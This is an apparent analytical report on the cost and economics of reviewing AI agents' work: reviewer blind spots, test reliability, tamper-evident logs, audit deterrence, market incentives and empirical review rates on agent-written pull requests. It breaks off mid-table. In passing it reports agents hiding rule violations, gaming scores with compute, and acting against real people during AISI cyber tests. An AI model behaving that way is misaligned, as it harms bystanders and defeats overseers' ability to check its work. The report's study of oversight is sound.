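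Machine reviewers may also be biased, because language models that act as judges tend to favour text they wrote themselves. A model with that bias is a poor choice to review its own drafts.

Even an unbiased reviewer adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the author. Suppose an agent's 100 changes include 20 faults and a reviewer normally catches 80% of faults. If the reviewer's blind spots are unrelated to the author's, it misses four faults. If half of the faults come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, it misses all ten of those and two of the others, for a total of twelve. The company pays the same for the review in both cases, so it can't judge the review's quality by the price.

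Chowdhury and colleagues note that review agents often check code from a model by the same provider. Buying the reviewer from another company should help, but that reviewer would still have missed the $45,000 payment if both agents had read the same outdated procedure. The reviewer also needs an independent source for the facts. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes that whenever an agent's record describes work as "verified", it should also name the checker, the evidence the checker used, how separate the checker was from the agent, and the rule for ending the check. That information costs almost nothing to record, and a buyer could use it to judge whether the check was independent.

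### Tests and proofs

Automated tests avoid some of these problems because they run the code instead of relying on a description of it. In March 2026, METR published a study of how reliable a passing test result is. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects that uses automated tests to check whether a proposed fix works. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

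The maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated score, and they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the original problem.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The 24-point gap is adjusted for this strictness; without the adjustment it is about 35 points. Maintainers are therefore not a perfect standard either, and when a company pays one person to review a change, the result depends partly on that person's taste.

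Agents might do better in practice than they did in this study. They had one attempt and could not respond to comments, as human developers usually can. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may write cleaner code.

A failed test was much more informative than a passed one. Maintainers also reviewed a small sample of failed changes, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one problem. A team can therefore reject failed changes without paying anyone to read them, and save its reviewers for the changes that pass.

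Mathematics allows a much stronger check than a software test, which tries only the cases that somebody wrote down. A mathematician or an AI model can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. However long the proof is, people need to read only the statement and its definitions, to make sure these express the intended claim. The check doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, or on whether the author's account of its reasoning is honest.

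Few tasks allow this, because someone has to define a correct result exactly, and the checker needs access to everything the result depends on. A program can confirm that an invoice matches a purchase order, but it can't tell from those two documents whether the consultants did the work or whether the payment policy on file is current. METR's maintainers rejected some changes for reasons that no one had written as a test, and a few of those reasons would be hard to write down at all.

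### Records that the agent can't change

Review might also deter violations. If an agent learns in training that violations lead to penalties, a few random audits could influence its behaviour even in cases that nobody audits. The economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden model this in an October 2026 working paper, summarised in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Nordqvist, 2026). In their model, an agent can break a rule and then spend effort hiding it.

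The basic logic fits in one line. Breaking the rule doesn't pay if

*a* × *e* × *P* > *G*

where *a* is the chance of an audit, *e* is the chance that the evidence survives until then, *P* is the penalty and *G* is what the agent gains. With an audit of one task in a hundred and evidence that always survives, the penalty has to be more than a hundred times the gain. If the evidence survives one time in ten, it has to be more than a thousand times the gain. If the agent can erase everything, no penalty is large enough.

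In Gans and Holden's full model, more frequent audits deter some violations but give the remaining violators more reason to hide what they did. A company could then detect fewer violations even if the actual number hasn't fallen. Rare audits deter everyone in the model only if the evidence survives, the agent can't tell in advance which tasks the company will audit, and the penalties are strong enough. These results are theoretical, and real agents may not respond to incentives this way. Deterrence also doesn't prevent honest mistakes, such as following an outdated procedure.

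Different companies are responsible for meeting the conditions. The penalties are part of the agent's objective, which a developer can shape in training but a deployer renting the agent mostly can't. The deployer can, however, keep records where the agent has no permission to change them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the American standards agency, has called for logs of this kind.

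Records of agents' work can be small and quick to check. *Soei* (2026) describes a prototype that stored five months of one developer's agent activity in 15 megabytes, in a form that reveals later changes. Checking the whole record took a third of a second and detected an entry that the researchers had altered on purpose. The prototype also removed passwords and similar secrets before saving anything. In the raw logs, 1,326 entries appeared to contain one.

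Secure storage protects the log's contents, but they may become less useful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before release and tracks the properties that make it possible to catch an agent doing something undesirable. Its paper *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Outside records, such as a bank's list of payments, don't depend on how open the model is.

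### Limiting the agent instead

Since reviewers miss so much, a company might get more safety per dollar by restricting what its agents can do. It could run them in a sandbox, a closed environment with no access to outside systems, or make their actions reversible, for example by holding every payment for three days. Or it could pay the vendor only for good results and let the vendor decide how to achieve them.

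Limiting what an agent can do has advantages over having people read its traces. Most of the cost of a limit comes once, while reading costs money on every task. If the payment system had refused anything above $25,000 without the procurement office's approval, it would have stopped the $45,000 payment without anyone reading a trace. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites some experimental support from a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use a computer. The choice of method affected how many problematic actions users faced more than it affected their ability to correct them.

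These measures work best against failures that someone foresaw. Whoever set the limit at $25,000 had to know that the threshold had fallen, and could have updated the procedure instead. A three-day hold helps only if somebody notices the problem within three days. Payment for results depends on which results the customer measures, so the agent that studied one fly would have earned its fee. A vendor that had to cover any loss would have a reason to look for dangers its customer never imagined, but only those whose losses someone would eventually discover and trace to the agent.

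A broad enough limit protects even against misuse that no one foresaw. An agent with no internet access can't misuse the internet, but it also can't do much of the work that companies buy agents for. AISI faced this choice in its tests of cyber capabilities, and gave agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. In a small number of runs, agents used that access to act against real people, which their task didn't call for. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute responded by pausing its riskiest cyber tests, tightening internet access, redesigning the tests and adding live monitoring.

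So even an organisation that specialises in dangerous AI behaviour didn't foresee the limits it would need, and when it added them, it chose to pay for monitoring too. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that containment depends on detection, because nobody can contain what they can't see. For a company with a small budget, it probably makes sense to start with cheap limits on the worst outcomes, such as large payments, and spend its review budget on the actions those limits still allow.

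## When would competing firms pay for review?

How much a firm spends on review depends mostly on how much of the damage from an error it would have to pay for itself. Let *r* now stand for the full cost of reviewing one task. Review cuts the chance of an error from *p* to *q*, and an error causes a loss of *L*. The firm bears a share *s* of that loss, and the rest falls on its customers or on outsiders. Buyers may also pay a premium *m* for evidence that someone reviewed the work. Society gains from a review when

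(*p* − *q*)*L* > *r*

but the firm gains when

*s*(*p* − *q*)*L* + *m* > *r*

Suppose a review costs $20 and cuts the chance of an error from 4% to 1.5%. An error causes a loss of $2,000, and the firm bears 30% of it. Each review then prevents an average loss of $50, well above its cost. But the firm saves only $15, so it will skip the review unless buyers pay over $5 extra for reviewed work.

With these numbers, for society, review is worth its cost once an error costs more than $800, but a firm that gets no premium won't start reviewing until an error costs more than $2,667. Between those two figures, the firm skips reviews that would benefit society.

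Above $2,667, the firm's own interest is enough to make it pay for review, as long as it could pay its share of the loss. A company worth $1 million can't bear 30% of a $100 million loss. A review that cuts the chance of such a loss by one in 100,000 is worth $1,000 to society but at most $10 to the company. Firms may therefore also neglect losses that are very rare and very large.

The example assumes reviewers catch 62.5% of errors, but people in several of the experiments described earlier caught about half. If reviewers catch half, each review prevents a loss of $40 and saves the firm $12, so buyers have to pay more than $8 extra.

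Better agents also weaken the case for review. If the agent's error rate falls to 1% and reviewers still catch half of the errors, a review prevents only $10 of losses on average and isn't worth $20 to anyone. A firm that stops reviewing most of a very reliable agent's work isn't necessarily cutting corners, but it has to keep reviewing a sample to know that the agent is still reliable.

### What a rival can charge

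Competition pushes prices towards costs, but each firm counts only the costs it bears. The table adds the price of review to the firm's share of expected losses, using the same $20 review and $2,000 error.

| Share of the loss the firm bears | Cost per task with review | Cost per task without review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $23 | $8 |
| 30% | $29 | $24 |
| 40% | $32 | $32 |
| 60% | $38 | $48 |
| 100% | $50 | $80 |

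If firms bear 30% of the losses from their agents' mistakes, a firm that skips review can undercut a rival that reviews by $5 per task, while its customers and outsiders lose an extra $35. If firms bear all of the losses, the firm that reviews can undercut the other by $30. Competition favours whichever practice costs the firm less, and in this example review becomes cheaper once firms bear more than 40% of the losses.

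A premium can make up the difference if the buyer bears part of the loss. A buyer who bears 20% of the loss saves $10 from each review, so both the buyer and the firm would gain from a $6 premium. The two can agree on review whenever their combined share of the loss exceeds 40%. If the firm bears 30%, the buyer 5% and outsiders 65%, review is still worth $50, but the firm and the buyer together save only $17.50. That is less than the review costs, so they will skip it.

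### Why buyers pay nothing for review they can't see

If some sellers review their work but buyers can't tell which ones, every seller gets the same price, which may include a small premium because the work might have been reviewed. A seller that stops reviewing keeps this premium and saves $20, while its own expected losses rise by only $15. Every other seller has the same reason to stop. As more of them do, buyers who understand the situation lower what they will pay, until *m* is zero.

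In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect agents' work to become what economists call a market for lemons, in which cheap unaudited work crowds out careful work. They also expect the reverse where buyers have credible proof of how an agent produced something. Such work should sell for more because the proof saves the buyer some checking and lowers the risk of a hidden failure.

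Buyers don't have to see every review. If a buyer checks a share *v* of tasks and withholds the premium when it finds no review, the firm's condition becomes

*s*(*p* − *q*)*L* + *v·m* > *r*

With a $10 premium, the buyer has to check more than half of the tasks. If the contract also imposes a $100 penalty for each missing review, checking one task in twenty is enough. But the buyer has to be able to confirm that the review happened, because a vendor can hand over a complete log that nobody has read.

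*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) simulates labour markets in which agents bid for work and build reputations. It suggests, without testing this, that free and perfect verification would make reputation redundant and leave sellers competing on price alone. Price competition needn't harm review if buyers insist on reviewed work and can recognise it. Careful sellers then compete with one another, and the premium falls towards the $5 that covers the difference in cost, so buyers keep most of the benefit.

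### When checking costs more than a firm will spend

Catalini and colleagues are pessimistic about where this leads. They compare what it costs to have an agent do a task with what it costs a person to verify the result. The cost to automate falls as compute and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is

wage × feedback delay / experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to learn whether a result is right, which might be milliseconds for a programming error and years for a start-up investment. Experience lets an expert judge the result sooner. Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour and has an experience score of 10, on an arbitrary scale. A result that proves right or wrong within two hours costs $20 to verify, and one that takes twenty hours costs $200. An expert with twice the experience would halve these costs at the same wage, but would raise them by half if they charged three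 times as much. Catalini and colleagues worry that experts' wages will rise faster than their efficiency, as in the second case.

A firm automates a task when an agent costs less than a person's wage. It can afford to verify the task when verification costs less than *B*, the most it is willing to spend on checking. Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. If agents can cheaply do 80% of tasks and people can afford to verify 50%, the gap is 30 percentage points.

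The gap can understate the problem, as the paper acknowledges, because agents may not be able to do some of the verifiable tasks. If only 40 of those 50 points overlap with what agents do, half of the automated work is too expensive to check.

Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen. More compute lets agents take over more tasks, including the routine work that teaches junior staff to judge results. In their simplified model, people's long-run experience is proportional to the time they spend on routine work and simulated practice. Halving that time eventually halves their experience and doubles the cost of verification.

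Firms may deploy agents anyway, because a firm saves money on every automated task and weighs this against only the losses it expects to bear itself. In the model, the firm chooses its budget *B* to minimise the cost of verification plus its liability for unverified failures. The best budget for the firm rises with liability and with the number of tasks, and falls as agents become better aligned with what people want. As liability approaches zero, the budget drops to the minimum. The break-even condition gives the same result when *s* and *m* are both close to zero.

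Firms also have a reason to leave checking to each other. One firm's checking produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that others can use for free, so each firm captures only part of the value. Catalini and colleagues sketch these arguments about underinvestment and leave the full formal treatment to a later version.

Review also benefits the firm directly, because experts' corrections are useful data for training the next agent. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse, since the experts are helping to automate their own jobs. If the record of each review were worth $6 as training data, the firm in the example would save $15 and gain $6, so it would pay for the $20 review without any premium.

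### Does verification have to depend on people?

The pessimistic result depends heavily on verification staying tied to human time, an assumption that is partly true by definition. When a program can do a check, such as a software test, Catalini and colleagues reclassify that check as ordinary execution. They use "verification" only for the checks that still need a person, so it can't get cheaper the way computing does.

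They consider using AI to check AI. Its cost falls towards zero as compute grows, but they add a large penalty for blind spots that the two systems share. They assume the size of this penalty and don't measure it. Shared blind spots are a real problem, but the reviewer in the earlier worked example caught eight of the twenty faults despite them. At a low enough price, that is better than no review, provided the firm doesn't cut its other checks in response.

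Catalini and colleagues may also overstate the cost of checking. They multiply the whole feedback delay by the expert's wage because the expert remains responsible until the outcome is known, but many reviewers don't have to wait that long. The wrongly approved $45,000 invoice might go unnoticed until an audit months later, but someone with the current payment policy could find the fault in minutes. Good evidence shortens the delay, and the remedies Catalini and colleagues propose include tools that provide it.

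Their treatment of unverified work is harder to accept. Only verified agent work adds to output in their model. Unverified work adds nothing, even if the agents are perfectly aligned and cause no harm. Yet in the example above, 96% of unreviewed tasks are right. Suppose each task is worth $200 when done correctly, and leave aside the cost of running the agent. For 1,000 tasks:

| | Value of the work | Expected losses | Cost of review | Net value |
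|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $200,000 | $80,000 | $0 | $120,000 |
| Full review | $200,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $150,000 |

Review adds $30,000. If unreviewed work were treated as worthless, review would appear to add $150,000. That assumption makes more sense for work in which one hidden fault can ruin everything else, such as a security hole in a shared system. For invoices or customer emails, it greatly overstates the harm of skipping review.

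### How competition can raise spending on safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about competition. In Tsoy's model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. Sometimes the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency is fined or its reputation suffers.

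The provider and the agencies can both reduce such accidents, for example by collecting more data for safety training. The provider invests first and then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies make their own safety investments and decide how much to sell.

Tsoy finds that the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Accidents are part of the cost of each sale, so an agency with fewer accidents can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole. The last row of the price table shows a similar effect, in which a firm that bears the whole loss can use review to undercut its rivals.

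The size of the effect depends on the number of firms *N* and on how interchangeable their products are. Tsoy measures the latter with *γ*, which runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. Tsoy's formulas imply that a cut in one firm's costs is worth more to that firm than to the industry by a factor of

(2 + *γ*(*N* − 2)) / (2 − *γ*)

With five firms and *γ* at 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If avoidable accidents are inversely proportional to the amount of safety data, each firm aims for about 1.5 times as much data as the industry would choose.

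That may still be too little. Tsoy also calculates the level of investment that would be best for firms and consumers together, counting the benefit consumers get from lower prices. With five firms, competition pushes investment above that level only if *γ* is higher than about 0.59. The calculation leaves out any harm to consumers that the firms don't pay for.

More competitors don't always mean more safety, either. With more rivals, each firm has fewer sales from which to recover its investment. Under the same assumptions, each firm aims for a third less safety data when there are ten firms than when there are two. If there are enough firms, the provider invests instead, because it can earn a return from all of them.

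This part of the result applies better to the upfront costs of reviewability than to the cost of reviewing each task. Tsoy's safety data is an upfront expense, like writing a company's invoice-matching rules as a program. Having a person review a task costs and saves the same amount whether the firm does a hundred tasks or a million.

The provider has weaker incentives than the agencies. Its safety work helps every agency, but its only return on that work is the fees it negotiates, which give it only part of the gain. Suppose it gets half the gain, charges a flat subscription, and needs four times as much data to double its contribution to safety. As long as the agencies also invest, the provider then spends about a quarter of what would be best for the industry. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid it to do more, but each negotiates alone.

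An agent vendor deciding whether to build complete, exportable traces is in a similar position.

### Why Tsoy's result may not carry over

The agencies in Tsoy's model invest in safety because Tsoy assumes they pay for accidents. Their customers respond to prices and quantities but not to safety, so the agencies can't charge more for being safer, and their only incentive is their share of the loss. If fines and lost reputation amounted to only a small part of the damage, the agencies would invest much less.

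The model also excludes catastrophic risks and covers only smaller errors that become rarer in a predictable way as safety training increases. It assumes that the firms are alike and that AI doesn't let one of them drive the others out of business. It therefore leaves out one of the main worries about competition, that a careless firm will take over the market before it suffers the consequences of its mistakes.

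Within the supply chain, it may not matter much who is liable. In an extension, Tsoy moves part of the agencies' liability to the provider. If they negotiate over both the agency's safety spending and the fee, the level of safety stays the same and only the fee changes. As with the buyer and seller above, the outcome depends on how much of the loss the parties to the deal bear together.

Another model suggests that firms don't always verify too little. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) considers agents that may divert computing capacity to something that earns them a good score without helping their owner. Owners can make this less attractive by paying for verification, such as hidden tests. But if every firm verifies more, production expands, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which partly offsets verification's effect on the agents.

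Pinter finds that firms buy slightly too much verification if their agents pose no risk to the wider economy. If the agents do pose such a risk, verification also protects other firms, and firms may buy too much or too little of it. But whenever there is a shared risk, moving a little money from AI capacity to verification makes people better off. So the main problem may be that firms run too many agents for the amount of verification they do, rather than that they spend too little on verification.

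### Cheaper compute can help or hurt

If machines do most of the reviewing, cheaper compute should make review cheaper, but it also makes the agents' own work cheaper. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies a similar trade-off among developers racing to build an advanced AI system. It uses the term "safety tax" for the extra cost of deploying a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one.

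In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning the race, but it can also make the system harder to keep safe. Three numbers determine the outcome:

- *α* measures how quickly safety improves with the compute spent on it.
- *β* measures the same for performance.
- *θ* measures how much better performance reduces safety.

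When the developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely if *θ* is below *α*/*β* and more likely if *θ* is above it. If *α* and *β* are both 0.5, the threshold is 1. When a developer then doubles its compute for both purposes, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2 to the power of (*α* − *θβ*), so they rise by 19% if *θ* is 0.5 and fall by 16% if *θ* is 1.5.

Something similar could happen with review. If cheaper compute halves the price of a $20 review, the firm in the first example will buy it, because the review saves the firm $15 and costs only $10. But the firm may use the cheaper compute to give its agents longer and more complicated jobs. If each job then takes three times as much reviewing, the price rises to $30, and the firm will skip the review again unless the stakes have grown too.

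When improving performance makes safety sufficiently harder, a small subsidy for one developer's compute can make a disaster more likely. A large enough subsidy makes one less likely, because the favoured developer gets so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of parameter values, not by proving them mathematically.

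Competition looks more harmful here than in Tsoy's model, largely because the developers are racing for a single prize and the compute they spend on safety doesn't help them win it. The travel agencies in Tsoy's model compete for sales, and having fewer accidents lowers the cost of each sale.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites two later race models that add to the concern. In one, dividing an industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed. In the other, hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

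People may respond to such pressure as the models suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and they also reacted to their opponent's previous actions. Most companies that process invoices aren't racing for a single prize, but one about to lose its largest customer to a faster rival might behave as if it were.

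### Which result applies to which work

Tsoy's optimism seems most justified when the firm bears most of the loss and learns of errors quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace. Delay by itself may matter less than the chance of escaping responsibility. If a firm is liable for the whole $2,000 but won't have to pay for five years, the loss is equivalent to about $1,242 today at an interest rate of 10%, so a $20 review still saves it $31. If only one error in three is traced to the firm, the saving falls to about $10, which is less than the review costs.

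When buyers can't see a seller's review, quick feedback can also partly make up for this by letting them judge the seller by its results. But they need results from many tasks to compare sellers. Suppose one seller's error rate is 4% and another's is 1.5%. A buyer would need about 340 tasks from each before the expected difference was twice its standard error, which measures how much the difference typically varies by chance. A large customer might have that many within a week. A small one might need years, and if errors take a year to surface, its figures will be for agents the sellers have already replaced.

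A company that uses agents to change its own online service is close to Tsoy's case. If a change stops customers from logging in, the company finds out within minutes and loses sales. Its managers can also see whether anyone reviewed the change. They therefore have good reason to require review, though they may still skip it to meet a deadline.

A bookkeeping firm that uses agents to process a small manufacturer's invoices is closer to the pessimistic case. Its contract may limit what it owes for mistakes, the manufacturer can't see whether anyone read the agents' logs, and an audit may be more than a year away. Unless the manufacturer asks for proof of review and sometimes checks it, the firm saves money by keeping the logs without reading them.

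## Are organisations reviewing agents' work or skipping it?

Almost all the evidence on how often people review agents' work comes from software projects. Outsiders can't see whether a bookkeeping firm reads its agents' logs, but most software projects handle changes as pull requests, and the site that hosts the code keeps every comment, approval and merge with a name and a time. In open projects, people skipped review of many agent-written changes in mid-2025 but seem to skip it less often now. In the one company with comparable published records, people skipped review more often as output grew.

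### What the 84% figure counts

The bleakest figure comes from *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, May 2026), which examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened in public projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). It found no recorded review for 61% of them and only machine comments on another 23%, so 84% showed no sign of human review. The pull requests come from AIDev, a public dataset that covers about seven months of 2025.

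Duma and colleagues also compared agents' changes with people's changes in the same repositories, the stores that hold a project's code and its history. There, 30.1% of agents' changes and 30.8% of people's changes had a recorded human participant. In the remaining repositories, about 90% of agents' changes had no recorded human participant. Human participation therefore seems to depend more on the project than on whether an agent wrote the change, although the comparison doesn't adjust for how large or difficult the changes were.

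A missing record also doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the work. Duma and colleagues treat a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone approved it silently. The developer who gave the agent its task may have read the code before opening the pull request, and teammates may have discussed it in a chat.

The 84% also includes changes that the projects didn't accept, and ignoring a bad change does the product no harm. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers 1,059 agent-written and 953 human-written pull requests from five repositories in the first half of 2025. It reports that maintainers merged only 12% of the agents' unapproved changes, compared with 61% of people's. In those projects, skipping approval looks like a privilege for trusted colleagues. Five repositories are too few to show how common this is.

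A recorded review can also overstate how closely a person checked a change. About 26% of people's comments on agents' changes in the shared repositories were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on people's changes. Duma and colleagues count most other comments as human review, including "lgtm" (looks good to me) and "thanks".

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read the records of agent-written changes by hand, using only projects with at least 500 stars and changes on which a person had commented. Of the 364 merged changes, 79% showed no sign that a reviewer had requested or made a correction, 15% showed that one had, and the rest were unclear. The record looks the same whether a change needed no correction or nobody read it closely.

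The figure also depended heavily on the agent. Reviewers intervened in 29 of 49 merged changes by GitHub's Copilot but in only 1 of 167 by OpenAI's Codex. Peralta and colleagues point to differences in how projects work. Another possible reason is that some developers inspect the code in the agent's interface, before the public record begins.

### More changes get a review, but perhaps a lighter one

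Public software projects have become much less likely to skip human review of agents' changes, according to a July 2026 study. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) sampled 3,000 public repositories with at least ten stars and at least one change each by an agent and a person. They collected the full history, up to February 2026, of the 2,860 they could still find. In mid-2025, projects merged over half of agents' changes with no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for people's changes, which had stayed near 14%.

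The median time to merge agents' changes rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026, while the median for people's changes rose from five hours to eight.

How often agents' changes were merged without review depended on the kind of change. Among projects that merged some changes unreviewed, the rate was 69% for agents' tests, 41% for their refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% for their bug fixes. The rate for people's changes stayed between 8% and 14%. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that projects sort agents' changes by risk. That would be a sensible way to save review time, and it resembles the two-stage checks that cut costs so much elsewhere.

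Skipping review of tests may be a poor way to save time, though, because a bad test can let later faults through even if it doesn't break the product. *Merged, Not Measured* examined performance fixes that came with tests. In 17 of 28 merged fixes, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't have detected the problem. Projects that use tests to decide which changes can skip review should probably still have the tests reviewed.

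Sorting changes by their outward features may not find the faulty ones. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that 4.5% of agents' merged changes needed a confirmed follow-up fix within 30 days. That is 1.62 times the rate for people's changes, which was therefore about 2.8%. The signals available at merging differed little between changes that needed a fix and those that didn't, and *Who Finishes the Job?* concludes that someone has to read the code.

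Agarwal and colleagues count a comment from the developer who ran the agent as human review, so how encouraging their no-review rate is depends on whether that developer should count as a reviewer. The table shows who took part, averaged over projects and over the whole period, including the early months, when there was little review.

| People involved before merging | Agents' changes | People's changes |
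|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent counts as the author, the developer who ran it is an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agents' changes got an independent review, compared with 48% of people's. If the agent counts as a tool, that developer is checking their own work, and the agents' figure drops to 25.4%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible. The stricter one seems more useful for judging whether reviews would catch misunderstandings, because a developer who gave the agent a wrong instruction may well approve code that follows it.

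People may also look less closely as they get used to agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people in the AIDev data, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. The approval rate for human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over those months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

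Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because a reviewer with justified trust would keep commenting as much as before. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they did not measure whether the agents' code improved. Reviewers also have less to complain about when they approve a change, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if everyone read just as carefully. The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests that reviewers were busier.

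This trend and the one Agarwal and colleagues describe can both be true, although their paper presents them as opposites. One concerns how many changes get any review, and the other how much attention each review gets. A project could go from ignoring half of its agents' changes to approving nearly all of them after a glance.

### How contributors pass the checking to maintainers

Open-source projects depend on maintainers, often volunteers, who decide which outside contributions to accept. Agents have made contributions much easier to write without making them equally easy to check.

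Suppose a contributor spends ten minutes having an agent write a change. Testing and explaining it properly would take another 40 minutes, and a maintainer could then review it in 20. If the contributor submits it unchecked, they save 40 minutes, but the maintainer needs an hour, 40 minutes more than before, to work out what the change is for, run it and test the cases the contributor ignored.

The contributor can use the saved time to submit more changes. In 50 minutes, a careful contributor produces one change that takes 20 minutes to review, while a careless one produces five that take five hours in total. The maintainer can avoid these long reviews by closing unexplained changes after two minutes each, but will lose any good ones among them.

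For *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries. Nearly four in five had reviewed at least ten pull requests they believed an AI had largely written. Since such changes became common, 78% had seen an increase in pull requests needing review, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. About 61% said low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were a problem, and 26% called them a major one. One respondent objected to work that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

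Rahman and colleagues call the transferred work "reviewability debt". It builds up when a change looks finished but the contributor hasn't explained its purpose, tested it properly or agreed to maintain it. The reviewer then has to supply what is missing or reject the change.

Most respondents wanted more evidence before they would spend time on AI-written work, but they didn't want to refuse it just because an AI had written it. The survey asked how likely they were to accept eight kinds of change without further explanation once the automated tests had passed. For simple clean-up, 86% were likely to accept a person's change and 74% an AI's. For refactoring that supposedly left the software's behaviour unchanged, the figures were 52% and 20%. For security-sensitive code they were 8% and 5%, so respondents wanted an explanation whether a person or an AI had written it.

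That contrasts oddly with the data from Agarwal and colleagues, where 41% of agents' refactoring went in unreviewed at the projects that skipped review. The samples differ, and people may describe stricter habits than they have. Developers may also trust their own agent's refactoring but not a stranger's.

Before starting a detailed review, 67% of respondents wanted the automated tests to pass, 57% wanted a clear description, and about 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The most common reasons for putting off a review were a vague, generic AI-written description (65%), a very large change (51%), and a change to the software's behaviour without added tests (51%). Only 19% said they applied the same entry conditions whoever wrote the code.

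These conditions return some of the work to the contributor only if they are hard to fake. A fluent description used to suggest that the author understood the change, but an agent can now write one in seconds. Respondents gave more weight to what happened during the review. For a newcomer's AI-written change, 82% considered a professional response to early feedback highly influential, and 81% said the same of solid testing evidence. An active GitHub profile impressed only 23%. An agent could also write the responses to feedback, so test results that a maintainer can reproduce may remain a useful requirement for longer.

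Of the 171 respondents who suggested a firmer rule, a third asked for evidence suited to the type of change, such as a practice run for a database migration. Another 18% wanted limits on volume, including a cap on how many AI-written changes one contributor may have open at once. A study by Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories already had rules on AI. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required a person's involvement.

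Some of the burden may fall on careful newcomers. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study of 294 repositories by Afroz and others, in which the merge rate for one-time contributors fell 18% below an estimate of what it would otherwise have been. Reviewers in the survey said they put less effort into teaching when they saw no sign of a person's work. A newcomer who used an agent but understood the result could therefore get a brusque checklist instead of the help they would once have got.

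The survey is good evidence of how these reviewers think about the burden, but it can't establish how large the burden is. Respondents chose to take part, and nobody timed their reviews. Some questions described low-effort AI submissions and may have encouraged complaints. Questions about people's changes always came before the matching questions about AI changes, so Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps in acceptance between the two as upper limits.

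### What gave way when a company doubled its output

Companies rarely publish their review records. The best exception is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company shared records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

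The company reached that point in ten months. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. After adjusting for changes that affected everyone in a given month, He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 46% to each developer's own use of AI. Developers don't seem to have raised the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median change grew from 35 lines to 61.

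Total output rose even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, because the company also had more active developers. But only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The other human reviews were approvals without comment.

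People reviewed more work in total, although these percentages seem to show a decline. The table below combines the shares with the growth in output. Its figures are approximate because the study's starting periods may not match exactly.

| For every 100 changes at the start | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
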